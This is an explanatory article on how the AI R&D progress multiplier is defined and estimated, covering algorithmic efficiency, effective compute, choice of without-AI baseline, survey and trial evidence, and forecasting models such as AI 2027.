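# How the AI research progress multiplier is defined

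## What the multiplier compares

The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how much artificial intelligence speeds up its own development. It is the pace at which an AI developer advances while its staff use AI in their research, divided by the pace at which the same developer would advance if they didn't. A multiplier of 1 means that using AI makes no difference to the pace. With a multiplier of 3, the developer makes as much progress in one month as it would make in three months without AI. Forecasters use the multiplier in models of how soon AI systems will reach some level of ability, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used a closely related measure as a safety threshold.

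Researchers can observe the pace of progress with AI tools, but they can only estimate the pace without them, because nobody can rerun the same period at the same company with the tools switched off. The estimate depends on what the estimator means by "progress", "AI" and "the same developer".

### What AI research consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas, for example about which technique might improve a model's performance or what causes an odd behaviour, and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which means writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, which at large scale involves spreading the work over many machines and watching for failures. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas.

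*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to the scenario AI 2027, uses a coarser split between selecting experiments and implementing them. In its sketch of a typical month, several teams each do one small training run a week, with even smaller warm-up runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that work at one size are tried at a larger one, and the best go into the big training run, the long computation in which the company's next model learns from data.

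Training compute is the computing power used to train the models themselves, and experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland picture most of a project's compute going to the big training run. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and 90% to experiments. Part of the difference may come from how the estimate defines experiments. It includes any training that did not directly affect the weights (the learned parameters) of a public product, so even a huge training run would count as an experiment if the company never released the model.

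Good ideas produce algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from a given amount of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. One such level is how well GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, predicts text. By their figure, the compute needed to reach it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out to a factor of about 2.5 a year.

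A developer can also get a better model by spending more compute on it. Effective compute puts both sources of progress on one scale:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) gives the example that one computing operation with 2025 algorithms may be worth ten with 2020 algorithms. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the logarithmic growth rates of the two add. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that include a tripling of algorithmic efficiency each year and a fourfold yearly growth in training compute. Together, these two estimates imply that effective compute grows 12x a year, with algorithms supplying about 44% of that growth on a logarithmic scale (log 3 / log 12). Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software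 intelligence explosion be*, assume that algorithms and compute each supply half.

The phrase "a fixed level of capability" is incomplete without a way to measure capability. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, points out that effective compute is undefined until someone picks a test of capability, because otherwise we can't tell when two models are equally good.

### The two conditions in AI 2027

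AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research, and uses the multiplier to express how much each new system helps. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparing the leading AI project under two conditions. In one, the project carries on as normal and uses AI to speed up algorithmic progress. In the other, it may not use AI for that purpose, though AI can still play a fixed role, such as generating training data. Neither version may scale up its compute significantly, and both have the staff OpenBrain would have had if past growth had continued.

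The multiplier is the number of weeks a project would need, without post-2024 AIs speeding up algorithmic progress, to match one week of work with them. If it would need five weeks, AI multiplies the project's productivity by five, and the multiplier is 5x.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier includes the effect of compute shortages but excludes the slowdown that occurs as researchers use up the easy discoveries. A project with AI would reach the hard discoveries sooner, so if the comparison covered equal periods of calendar time, its measured pace would fall even if the AI were still helping as much as before.

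In symbols, write g1 for the pace with AI and g0 for the pace without it. If N weeks at g0 cover the same ground as one week at g1, then N × g0 = g1, and the multiplier M is that N:

M = g1 / g0

Algorithmic efficiency compounds, so the multiplier M compares growth rates, such as doublings per year, rather than the factors by which efficiency grew. Suppose efficiency rises ninefold in a year with AI and would have risen threefold without it. The developer without AI would need two years to reach ninefold, so M is 2, rather than the 3 you would get by dividing 9 by 3.

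### Why the pace without AI has to be an estimate

Even g1 is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of algorithmic progress across the whole development process, 3.5x a year and 10x a year, and the larger implies a pace almost twice the smaller (arithmetic). But g1 can at least be estimated from existing models. The developer's pace before it had useful AI tools doesn't work as a stand-in for g0, because headcount, compute and the difficulty of the remaining problems have also changed since then.

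Treating today's pace as g0 also fails. The AI Futures Project did roughly this in its forecasting model until mid-2026, when it dropped the shortcut because it estimated that AI had begun to speed up progress by a non-negligible amount. Had it kept the shortcut, it would have underestimated how fast effective compute was growing. Each unit of effective compute would then have seemed to add more capability than it does, and the model would have predicted full automation of coding too early.

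That leaves experiments, surveys and models.

In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that randomly selected which tasks open-source developers could use AI on. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own views, recalls that developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them by about 20% on average. The trial did compare work with and without AI, but only on single coding tasks and with tools that are now old. A trial of the multiplier itself would require a company to go without AI for months. Smaller trials have also become difficult. The AI Futures Project cites a METR result of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

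Surveys are cheaper, but respondents have to imagine g0. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and chose to ask how much more value they were creating with AI. Asking how long their current tasks would have taken without AI could give a different answer, because people take on different tasks when they have it. Epoch AI, a research institute, had the same problem when it studied one code repository. It had no unassisted engineers to compare with, so it used language models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. It treats the resulting speed-up as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something else.

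Models estimate M by combining something countable with assumptions. Kwa begins with Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes a weight for coding within research and borrows one for research labour relative to compute. In his simplest version, the eightfold rise in code gives an overall speed-up of about 1.8x. Of the three methods, models come closest to measuring the quantity in the definition, but they also depend most on guesses. The trial had a proper control group but measured something much narrower.

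### Acceleration and automation are different quantities

Acceleration is a change of pace over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents an acceleration on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have focused their training. The paper compares g1 in one period with g1 in an earlier one and does not use g0. Suppose a developer buys a lot of compute and both paces double, g1 from 1.5 to 3 and g0 from 1 to 2. Progress has accelerated twofold, but the multiplier is still 1.5. If instead the multiplier rises from 1 to 1.5 while g0 falls by a third because the research has become harder, g1 stays the same and an outside observer sees no acceleration.

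Some writers mean something stronger, that AI keeps raising the pace of AI progress with no growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They calculate that it would require R&D productivity to rise by at least 15% for every one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point, and they think it has been rising. On those numbers, AI speeds up research, so M is above 1, but the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain the inputs are, and the 9% is based on engineers' reported gains, which the METR trial gives some reason to distrust.

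Automation is the share of research work that AI does. Chan and colleagues use the word for AI carrying out parts of the research process, and they propose separate measures of its effect on the pace of progress. The amount of work AI does can differ greatly from how much it speeds up progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI that made coding about 100 times faster would speed up algorithmic progress only about 5 times, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results. They also describe a hypothetical AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Researchers would spend half their time exactly as before, but progress could still more than double because they would learn more from each experiment.

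### From takeoff models to company thresholds

The comparison predates the term "AI research progress multiplier." Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the compute needed for human-level AI by analogy with the brain, and converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of training compute. Davidson's 2023 model extended this approach by adding AI's own contribution to research. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, and he put that gap at a factor of 10,000 in effective compute.

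Davidson's simple calculation, with human investment alone, gave about 8 years. A more careful treatment of human investment, with more bottlenecks, gave about 12. When he let AI automate part of the work, the estimate fell to about 5. Dividing 12 by 5 gives an average speed-up of 2.4x. This is a multiplier in a broad sense, because AI in Davidson's model also improves chips and enlarges the economy that pays for them.

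Kokotajlo and Lifland narrowed the comparison to algorithmic progress and made the multiplier an explicit input. They forecast 5x for an AI that matches the best human coder at much greater speed and lower cost, 25x for one that does the same for the best AI researcher, and 2,000x for artificial superintelligence. They estimated how long humans alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then used the multipliers to shorten that time. They call the 5x "just a guess", and their timeline depends a good deal on such guesses. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), the same group, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later, in significant part because it now expected smaller research speed-ups before that point.

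Companies have since taken up the idea for safety purposes. Kwa quotes an April 2026 document in which Anthropic judges its progress against a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace. This threshold differs from M = 2 because the overall pace includes what a developer gains from more training compute, which Kokotajlo and Lifland hold almost fixed. A company could therefore be above 2 by their definition without meeting Anthropic's threshold.

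Anyone who defines a multiplier has to settle several such matters:

- What counts as progress? It could be finished tasks, algorithmic efficiency, or the capability of the models, whatever the source of the improvement.
- Which AI disappears in the without-AI case? Removing every AI tool, removing those built after 2024 and removing only the newest model give three different values of g0.
- Do the people in that case do the work they are doing now, more slowly, or the work they would have chosen if they had never had AI?
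- How much compute and how many staff does the developer without AI have? If the answer is simply its current headcount, a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing people.
- At what date does the comparison apply? The tools change within months, and M changes with them.

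## What is being sped up: tasks, algorithms or AI progress as a whole

The narrowest thing AI can speed up is a single task, such as fixing a bug. Experimenters can measure this speedup directly by allowing people to use AI on some tasks and not on others, as METR did in its early-2025 trial. But the time a task takes doesn't show whether the task was worth doing, or how long the researchers then waited for an experiment to finish. Labour uplift is a broader measure that covers everything a worker accomplishes with AI, but it still measures the staff's output rather than progress in the models they are building.

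Counting research results comes closer to what the models describe. METR (2026), in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, plotted the public data it could find on discoveries in several fields. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematical discoveries somewhat, but METR saw no dramatic acceleration in discoveries of optimisations, which are probably the closest of the three to algorithmic research. METR calls these observations very loose, and AI companies may be making discoveries that they don't publish.

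A count also treats a minor result and a major one as equal. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that the number of academic papers per year had grown fastest in artificial intelligence. But papers did not seem to contain more results, judging by their figures, tables and theorems. Output per author had risen since November 2022, but mostly because papers had more coauthors, and a paper with six authors can count towards the output of all six. A company that counted its own experiments would have a similar problem, since many experiments never affect a model.

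### Algorithmic progress as a growth rate

AI 2027's multiplier describes how much faster algorithmic progress goes, with each research result weighted by how much training compute it saves. Algorithmic progress excludes gains from spending more on training. Despite the name, most estimates of it include gains from better data. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) argues that better data may account for most of the measured gains, and he prefers the term "software progress".

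Researchers can measure the compute saved by better algorithms by working out how much less compute today's algorithms need to match an old model, or how much more the old algorithms would need to match a new one. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the second number could be far larger, because some old methods might never reach the new model's level with any amount of compute. They compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best engines. The second number is also harder to measure, since developers have little reason to train enormous models with outdated methods.

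Each saving multiplies the ones before it, so algorithmic efficiency grows roughly exponentially, and the multiplier acts on the exponent. If efficiency grows by a factor G each year without AI, then with a constant multiplier M it grows over t years by

G^(M × t)

Take G = 3 and M = 2, as an illustration. Efficiency then grows 3² = 9x in a year. Doubling the 3 to get 6x would be a mistake, because a developer that goes from 3x to 6x a year has sped up by only 1.63 (log 6 / log 3). Doubling times are easier to handle, because the multiplier simply divides them:

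doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / (M × log G)

If efficiency grows 3x a year, it doubles every 7.6 months. A multiplier of 2 would shorten the doubling time to 3.8 months, and a multiplier of 5 would raise growth from 3x to 243x a year.

### When discoveries get harder

In the example, AI fits two years of progress into one, which requires the developer to keep up the doubled pace as it uses up the easier discoveries. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two easy gains that AI research has already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Developers can't repeat either gain, and they have kept progress going by using more researchers and compute each year.

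So doubling each week's research effort does not permanently double the growth rate. Suppose that each doubling of a developer's accumulated research doubles its algorithmic efficiency. (Tadepalli's central estimate is close to this, at 2.1x, but it has a wide interval and is based mainly on the cost of running models rather than training them.) The developer starts with 1 unit of accumulated research. Without AI, it adds 2 units in the first year and 6 in the second, so efficiency goes from 1 to 3 to 9.

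If AI doubles the research done each week, the developer adds 4 units in the first year and 12 in the second, so efficiency goes from 1 to 5 to 17. In the first year efficiency grows 5x instead of 3x, which makes the pace 1.46 times as fast. In the second year it grows 3.4x instead of 3x, so the pace is only 1.11 times as fast. The speedup shrinks because the developer has reached harder problems, even though AI helps as much as before. For efficiency to keep growing 9x a year, the developer's research effort would also have to grow 9x a year.

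Kokotajlo and Lifland would give this developer a multiplier of 2 in both years, because their multiplier leaves out diminishing returns. They explain in a footnote that they want to isolate algorithmic progress as a variable in their forecast, and that the most obvious ways of adjusting for harder discoveries are very sensitive to technical choices, such as whether to take the logarithm of the measure. In the first year of the illustration, efficiency rises by 4 instead of 2, which is a ratio of 2, but taking logarithms reduces the ratio to 1.46.

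Their forecast does account for diminishing returns, through its estimates of how long humans alone would need to reach each milestone. They assume 10 years' worth of research before AI matches the median researcher at a leading company. In one worked case, AI needs another 5 years' worth to match the best researcher while running far faster and in many copies, so accumulated research grows by a factor of 1.5. They define the next step, to an AI vastly better than the best researcher, as twice as large. Research then has to grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years' worth to about 34, which would take humans alone 19 years. If they also shrank the multiplier as discoveries got harder, they would count the same difficulty twice.

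This makes their multiplier a good input for a forecasting model, but a poor description of what an outside observer would measure. Comparing efficiency at the start and end of the first year would give the observer the 1.46.

### Estimates of the rate

The multiplier is a ratio, so you can state it without knowing how fast algorithms improve, but the growth it implies depends on that rate. If efficiency grows 3x a year without AI, M = 2 means 9x a year. If it grows 10x a year without AI, M = 2 means 100x, and the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 1.8.

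The published estimates don't settle which of these is closer. The 3x in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration comes from a 2024 estimate for pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Ho gives the estimate's 95% interval as 1.5x to 64x. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found a similar rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, got 6x with their main method and 20x with an alternative. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran training experiments instead of relying on data about existing models, and their results imply a lower figure.

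| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Range | Doubling time (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the scale of large training runs | 2.2x | – | 10.4 months |
| Tadepalli, pooling four estimates | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x | 9.0 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 2x to 40x | 6.6 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 6x | 2x to 50x | 4.6 months |
| Ho, best guess for all training | 10x | 2x to 50x | 3.6 months |
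| Ho, Denain and colleagues, alternative method | 20x | 7x to 40x | 2.8 months |

The rows measure slightly different things. Tadepalli relies primarily on the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, while the others concern the compute needed to train it. Ho's range is an 80% interval, and he warns that his guess might change for trivial reasons.

The main problem is a shortage of data. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the top. With so few models to compare, a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. Statistical models are less sensitive to such cases, but they require assumptions.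 One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result badly. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

A multiplier inferred by comparing paces can reflect differences in measurement rather than a speedup from AI. Suppose an analyst takes 3x as the pace without AI from one study and 10x as the current pace from another. The ratio of the growth rates is 2.1 (log 10 / log 3), but this apparent doubling may only reflect that the two studies measured the same thing differently.

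It is also unclear how much of the measured progress comes from new algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, the efficiency gain over that period would be about a millionfold, and Ho doubts that the algorithms changed enough to explain it. Better data is one likely reason, and another is that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 computing operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend holds to 10^23 operations, the gain exceeds 20,000x. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale at 2023 compute levels, and most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size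 and data.

If this is right, some of what we call algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs, and researchers with better AI tools could not have produced it without the extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Better algorithms then help only until efficiency equals compute. A developer with a multiplier of 10 and a fixed amount of compute would reach that limit sooner but make no further progress after it.

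The extreme case may never arise. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations goes about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because compute was growing, and that they might look for other kinds if compute were fixed.

### From algorithms to effective compute

Effective compute is a broader output, because it also includes growth in training compute. A developer that uses AI only to improve its algorithms speeds up only part of that growth. If algorithms would supply a share s of it without AI, and training compute grows as it would have anyway, then

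total speed-up = s × M + (1 − s)

For example, if algorithms supply two thirds of AI progress and training compute supplies one third, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress makes total progress 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 = 1.67 times as fast.

Two thirds is towards the high end of what the evidence supports for algorithms' share of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to training compute, which would make the total speed-up 1.5x. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4x to 5x a year. With algorithmic efficiency growing 3x a year, that gives algorithms a share of 41% to 44%, and with Ho's 10x it gives 59% to 62%. If compute grew 4x a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 16x a year for the share to reach two thirds. Whitfill and colleagues studied a different output, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how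 long a skilled human needs, that an AI completes with 50% reliability. They attribute 46% of its growth to algorithms, and Tadepalli uses a range of 31% to 71%. Over that range, M = 2 gives a total speed-up of 1.31x to 1.71x.

The calculation has to use the share of progress that algorithms would supply without AI. Suppose algorithms supply two thirds of the progress we observe today, and AI has already doubled the pace of algorithmic progress. Without AI, algorithms would have supplied half, so the total speed-up is 1.5x. Using the observed two-thirds share would wrongly give 1.67x.

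Kokotajlo and Lifland make the same conversion in the other direction. They used a survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster overall progress would be with 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. The answers averaged about 5x. Because this figure covered all progress, they doubled it to about 10x to get a figure for algorithms alone. The formula gives 9x, but the difference is small compared with the range of answers, from about 1.5x to 20x.

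### METR's forecasts of a tripling

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, on whether growth in effective compute might triple. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects.

METR measured the growth in effective compute from an earlier model to a later, better one. This growth is the factor by which a team would have had to increase compute to match the later model with the algorithms of the earlier model's time, given about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. For example, if the later model used twice the compute and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, the factor is 4. To decide when two models perform equally well, METR imagined a panel of experts judging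 their economic value.

The forecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. A year's worth of progress at the earlier pace would then take four months. The exponential growth rate would triple, so the yearly growth factor would be cubed. For example, if effective compute had grown 12x a year in the earlier period, it would have to grow 1,728x a year in the two-year period.

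The experts gave this a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate significantly, and that improvements made after pre-training were the most likely to speed up. When METR told them to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' more than doubled to 18%. When the experts assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, they considered a tripling more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

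These probabilities count growth from any cause, including a sudden rise in spending on chips, and the comparison is with 2018–2024 rather than with the same developer without AI, so they are not probabilities that the multiplier reaches 3. If algorithms supply half of progress and compute keeps growing as before, AI would have to speed up algorithmic progress 5x to triple the total (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 = 3). Kokotajlo and Lifland also guess 5x for an AI that can do the job of the best human coder. The medians are rough because there were only 18 participants, some of whom seem to have understood the concepts differently, and METR presents them as suggestive.

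### Capability scores, narrow and broad

A capability index is the broadest of these outputs. It registers any improvement from algorithms, data or compute that affects the tests in the index. It leaves out a model's cost and any ability that nobody has tested.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the multiplier applies directly to points per year, because scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. Growth of 12x a year would therefore add about 16 points a year, and doubling the overall pace would raise that to about 32.

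The measured speed-up depends a good deal on which tests go into the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Epoch's index with Anthropic's. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the high end. If AI assistance helps a company improve its models' coding faster than their mathematics, the two indices will give different speed-ups for the same work. Developers can also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks.

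Cunningham and colleagues divide capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to keep speeding up its own research. For example, an AI might become very good at making training code run faster, which would speed up the company's algorithmic progress without making its models better at jobs where a good result is hard to recognise. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, mostly in fields like software, games and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

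Even algorithmic progress may speed up in only some parts of training. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI helps researchers make one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double, and further work on that process will hardly help. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Someone who measured the multiplier during the spurt would get a high number that would soon be out of date.

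The division between narrow and broad is an acknowledged simplification. An AI trying only to raise benchmark scores might find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which could improve models at almost everything.

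## What is removed in the without-AI case

Removing more AI systems, or removing them from more of the work, lowers g0 (the pace without AI) and raises the multiplier.

### From no AI at all to last year's models

The simplest comparison removes every AI system. In a survey, METR asked technical workers how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a March 2026 poll of 130 members of the company's research teams that used a similar baseline. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without access to any AI models.

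Other writers remove only AI newer than some date. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt uses Ajeya Cotra's "parity" milestone. A company reaches parity in AI research when it would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to AI from 2020. In an earlier post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), Greenblatt measures AI's help relative to the systems publicly available in January 2023. When he compares AI with human experts, he allows the experts no AI newer than that, because they might otherwise pass every question to an AI and he would be comparing the AI with itself.

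Kokotajlo and Lifland remove only AIs from after 2024. Their table of results describes the same multiplier as a speed-up over "humans-only" research, which, read literally, means research without any AI. For example, if the AI of 2024 already made progress 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, their 5x multiplier for an AI that matches the best human coder would be 5.5x over no AI.

The narrowest comparison removes only the newest generation of models, and it suits a company that wants to know what its latest model has added.

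The table shows how much the choice matters for an imaginary company. The speed-ups in the middle column are illustrative, and the last column is calculated from them.

| AI the developer may still use | Speed-up from that AI over none | Multiplier for today's AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.95x |
| AI from 2020 | 1.00x | 1.95x |
| AI from January 2023 | 1.02x | 1.91x |
| AI from the end of 2024 | 1.10x | 1.77x |
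| Last year's AI | 1.30x | 1.50x |

The multiplier is nearly the same for the oldest baselines because early AI did little research work. Most of the variation comes from whether a baseline includes the recent tools that people found useful.

### Chaining multipliers

Multipliers with different baselines combine by multiplication. If last year's tools gave 1.3x over none, and today's give 1.5x over last year's, then today's give 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95x over none. The pace with last year's tools cancels out:

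(g_today / g_last year) × (g_last year / g_none) = g_today / g_none

Adding the gains of 30% and 50% would wrongly give 1.8x.

METR's survey has similar figures, although they describe the value of individual people's work rather than a company's progress. The median respondent reported 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027, all compared with no AI. If the medians are treated as one typical worker's answers, dividing them implies that the AI of March 2026 was worth about 1.54 times the AI of a year earlier, and that respondents expected a further 1.25x by March 2027.

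If the baseline moves forward with each release, the reported multiplier can hide a large total speedup. Suppose each of five generations of models makes research 1.3 times as fast as the generation before did. The company would report 1.3x every time, while the multiplier over the original tools rose to 3.7x. Comparing each model with its predecessor would never trigger a safety threshold of 2x, even though the third generation would cross it when measured from the original tools.

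Chaining works only if the middle pace is the same in both ratios. Last year's 1.3x applies to last year's staff doing last year's research. The same tools might give 1.4x today because people have learned to use them, and the chained figure would then be 2.1x. They might also give less than 1.3x if the research has shifted to problems they help with less. Both ratios therefore have to describe the same developer at the same date.

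### The static role of AI

The without-AI case still has to include some AI, because researchers at an AI company experiment on models and use them to train other models. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore let AI keep what they call a "static role", in which it may generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model), take part in distillation (training one model to imitate another), and be the subject of experiments. It may not improve the training process, suggest or prioritise experiments, or help to implement them. This is meant to count AI's help only with the kind of work that human researchers do now.

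Suppose a developer has a fixed procedure in which one model writes practice problems and another marks the answers. In the without-AI case, the developer can keep running this procedure, but it cannot ask a model to work out why the problems are too easy and rewrite the procedure, because that would be a researcher's job.

The static-role rule raises g0, so it gives a lower multiplier than a complete ban. How much lower depends on which models fill the role, and Kokotajlo and Lifland don't specify how recent those models can be. A developer allowed to grade answers with this year's best model keeps some of the benefit of newer AI. Limiting it to a model from 2024 lowers g0 and raises the multiplier.

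The boundary is also hard to draw. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that AI coders could cheaply build richer training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and they think the gain should count towards the speed-up. Yet AI would be making these environments for another AI to learn from, as it does with synthetic data. The difference seems to be that engineers would otherwise have built the environments themselves. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that their clarifications "seem inelegant" and invite better ones.

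### Do reasoning models already imply a large multiplier?

The same difficulty came up in the replies to Greenblatt's 2024 post. Greenblatt had defined a 2x labour acceleration as AI help that is as useful to a company as having its employees work twice as fast. One commenter pointed out that companies use other AIs heavily to generate data and evaluate answers when training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

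The commenter imagined a company whose employees think twice as fast but can't use earlier AIs for either purpose. The commenter wasn't sure whether it could build equally capable models on the same budget, but thought it plausible that the current way of training reasoning models would not work at all. If the company had to use a much worse method, the loss could outweigh the benefit of faster employees. In that case, by Greenblatt's definition, the AI used in training the first reasoning models would already have been worth more than a doubling of everyone's speed, which is not what he had meant to describe.

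The commenter gave no measurement of how much AI-made data and AI graders contribute. Losing them might matter less in programming and mathematics, where ordinary software can check many of the answers. But the objection doesn't depend on an exact figure. Suppose losing both would halve a company's pace, and AI assistants make its research 1.3 times as fast on top of that. Removing all three gives a multiplier of 2 × 1.3 = 2.6x, while the static-role rule gives 1.3x.

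Greenblatt replied that he meant AI speeding up work that employees might do or would typically do. He noted that using AIs to generate data or evaluate answers includes even reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. So he would count those uses only where they replace work employees would otherwise do. He admitted that this made the definition less precise.

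Greenblatt also proposed a definition restricted to research engineering. Under this definition, AI gives an acceleration of X if applying it to research engineering is as useful as making research engineers X times more productive. Trials could in principle measure this acceleration, though he thought it would become less meaningful in the longer term.

The commenter answered that the new definition could fail in the opposite way. An AI might speed up the tasks people typically do by less than 2x, yet be so good at mass-producing training environments that it causes a rapid rise in AI capabilities. The commenter thought this unlikely in the short term, and suggested a threshold that is met when AI either accelerates human work by 2x or makes overall AI progress more than 1.5 times as fast. This threshold would work better as a warning, but it would not describe AI's help with a single number.

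The choice of rule matters less for forecasting if the forecaster uses the same rule for the multiplier and for the estimate of how long humans alone would need. Kokotajlo and Lifland use their static-role rule for both. In the illustration, a step takes two years under the static-role rule, where the multiplier is 1.3, and four years under a complete ban, where it is 2.6. Dividing the time by the multiplier gives about 1.5 years in both cases. The forecast would be wrong if the multiplier came from one rule and the human-only time from the other.

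### Losing AI suddenly, or never having had it

Suppose a company loses its AI tools overnight. Its engineers are out of practice at working without them, and they have inherited a lot of code that AI wrote. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) says one downside of AI-written code is that it has become more common for nobody, including the AIs, to understand parts of it well.

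A company that had always worked without AI would probably have hired different people, kept its code simple enough to maintain by hand, and chosen projects that suited its staff. It should progress faster than a company in the first months after suddenly losing AI, so using it as the baseline gives a lower multiplier. For example, if a company makes 3 units of progress a month with AI and would make 1 unit in the month after losing it, the short-run multiplier is 3. If the company would make 2 units a month had it always worked without AI, the long-run multiplier is 1.5.

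However, a company that suddenly loses AI still owns the software, data and experimental results that AI helped to produce. For a while, these could keep its pace above that of a company that never had them, lowering the short-run multiplier. The short-run multiplier is still likely to be higher, but it doesn't have to be.

People's choice of tasks adds to the gap. Redwood Research guesses that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic might have taken 3 to 20 times as long to do their April 2026 work without AI. It estimates that AI raised their engineering productivity by a factor of only around 1.6, because they had taken on more of the tasks where AI helps most. If they suddenly lost AI but kept the same to-do list, the slowdown would be closer to the 3 to 20 times figure. METR (2026) found that the time AI saves on the mix of tasks people switch to is at least as large as the gain in value.

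Kokotajlo and Lifland lean towards the long-run version, giving any researchers added in their without-AI case time to adapt. They acknowledge that the two projects might pursue different research agendas, but for simplicity they reduce such differences to a single measure of progress.

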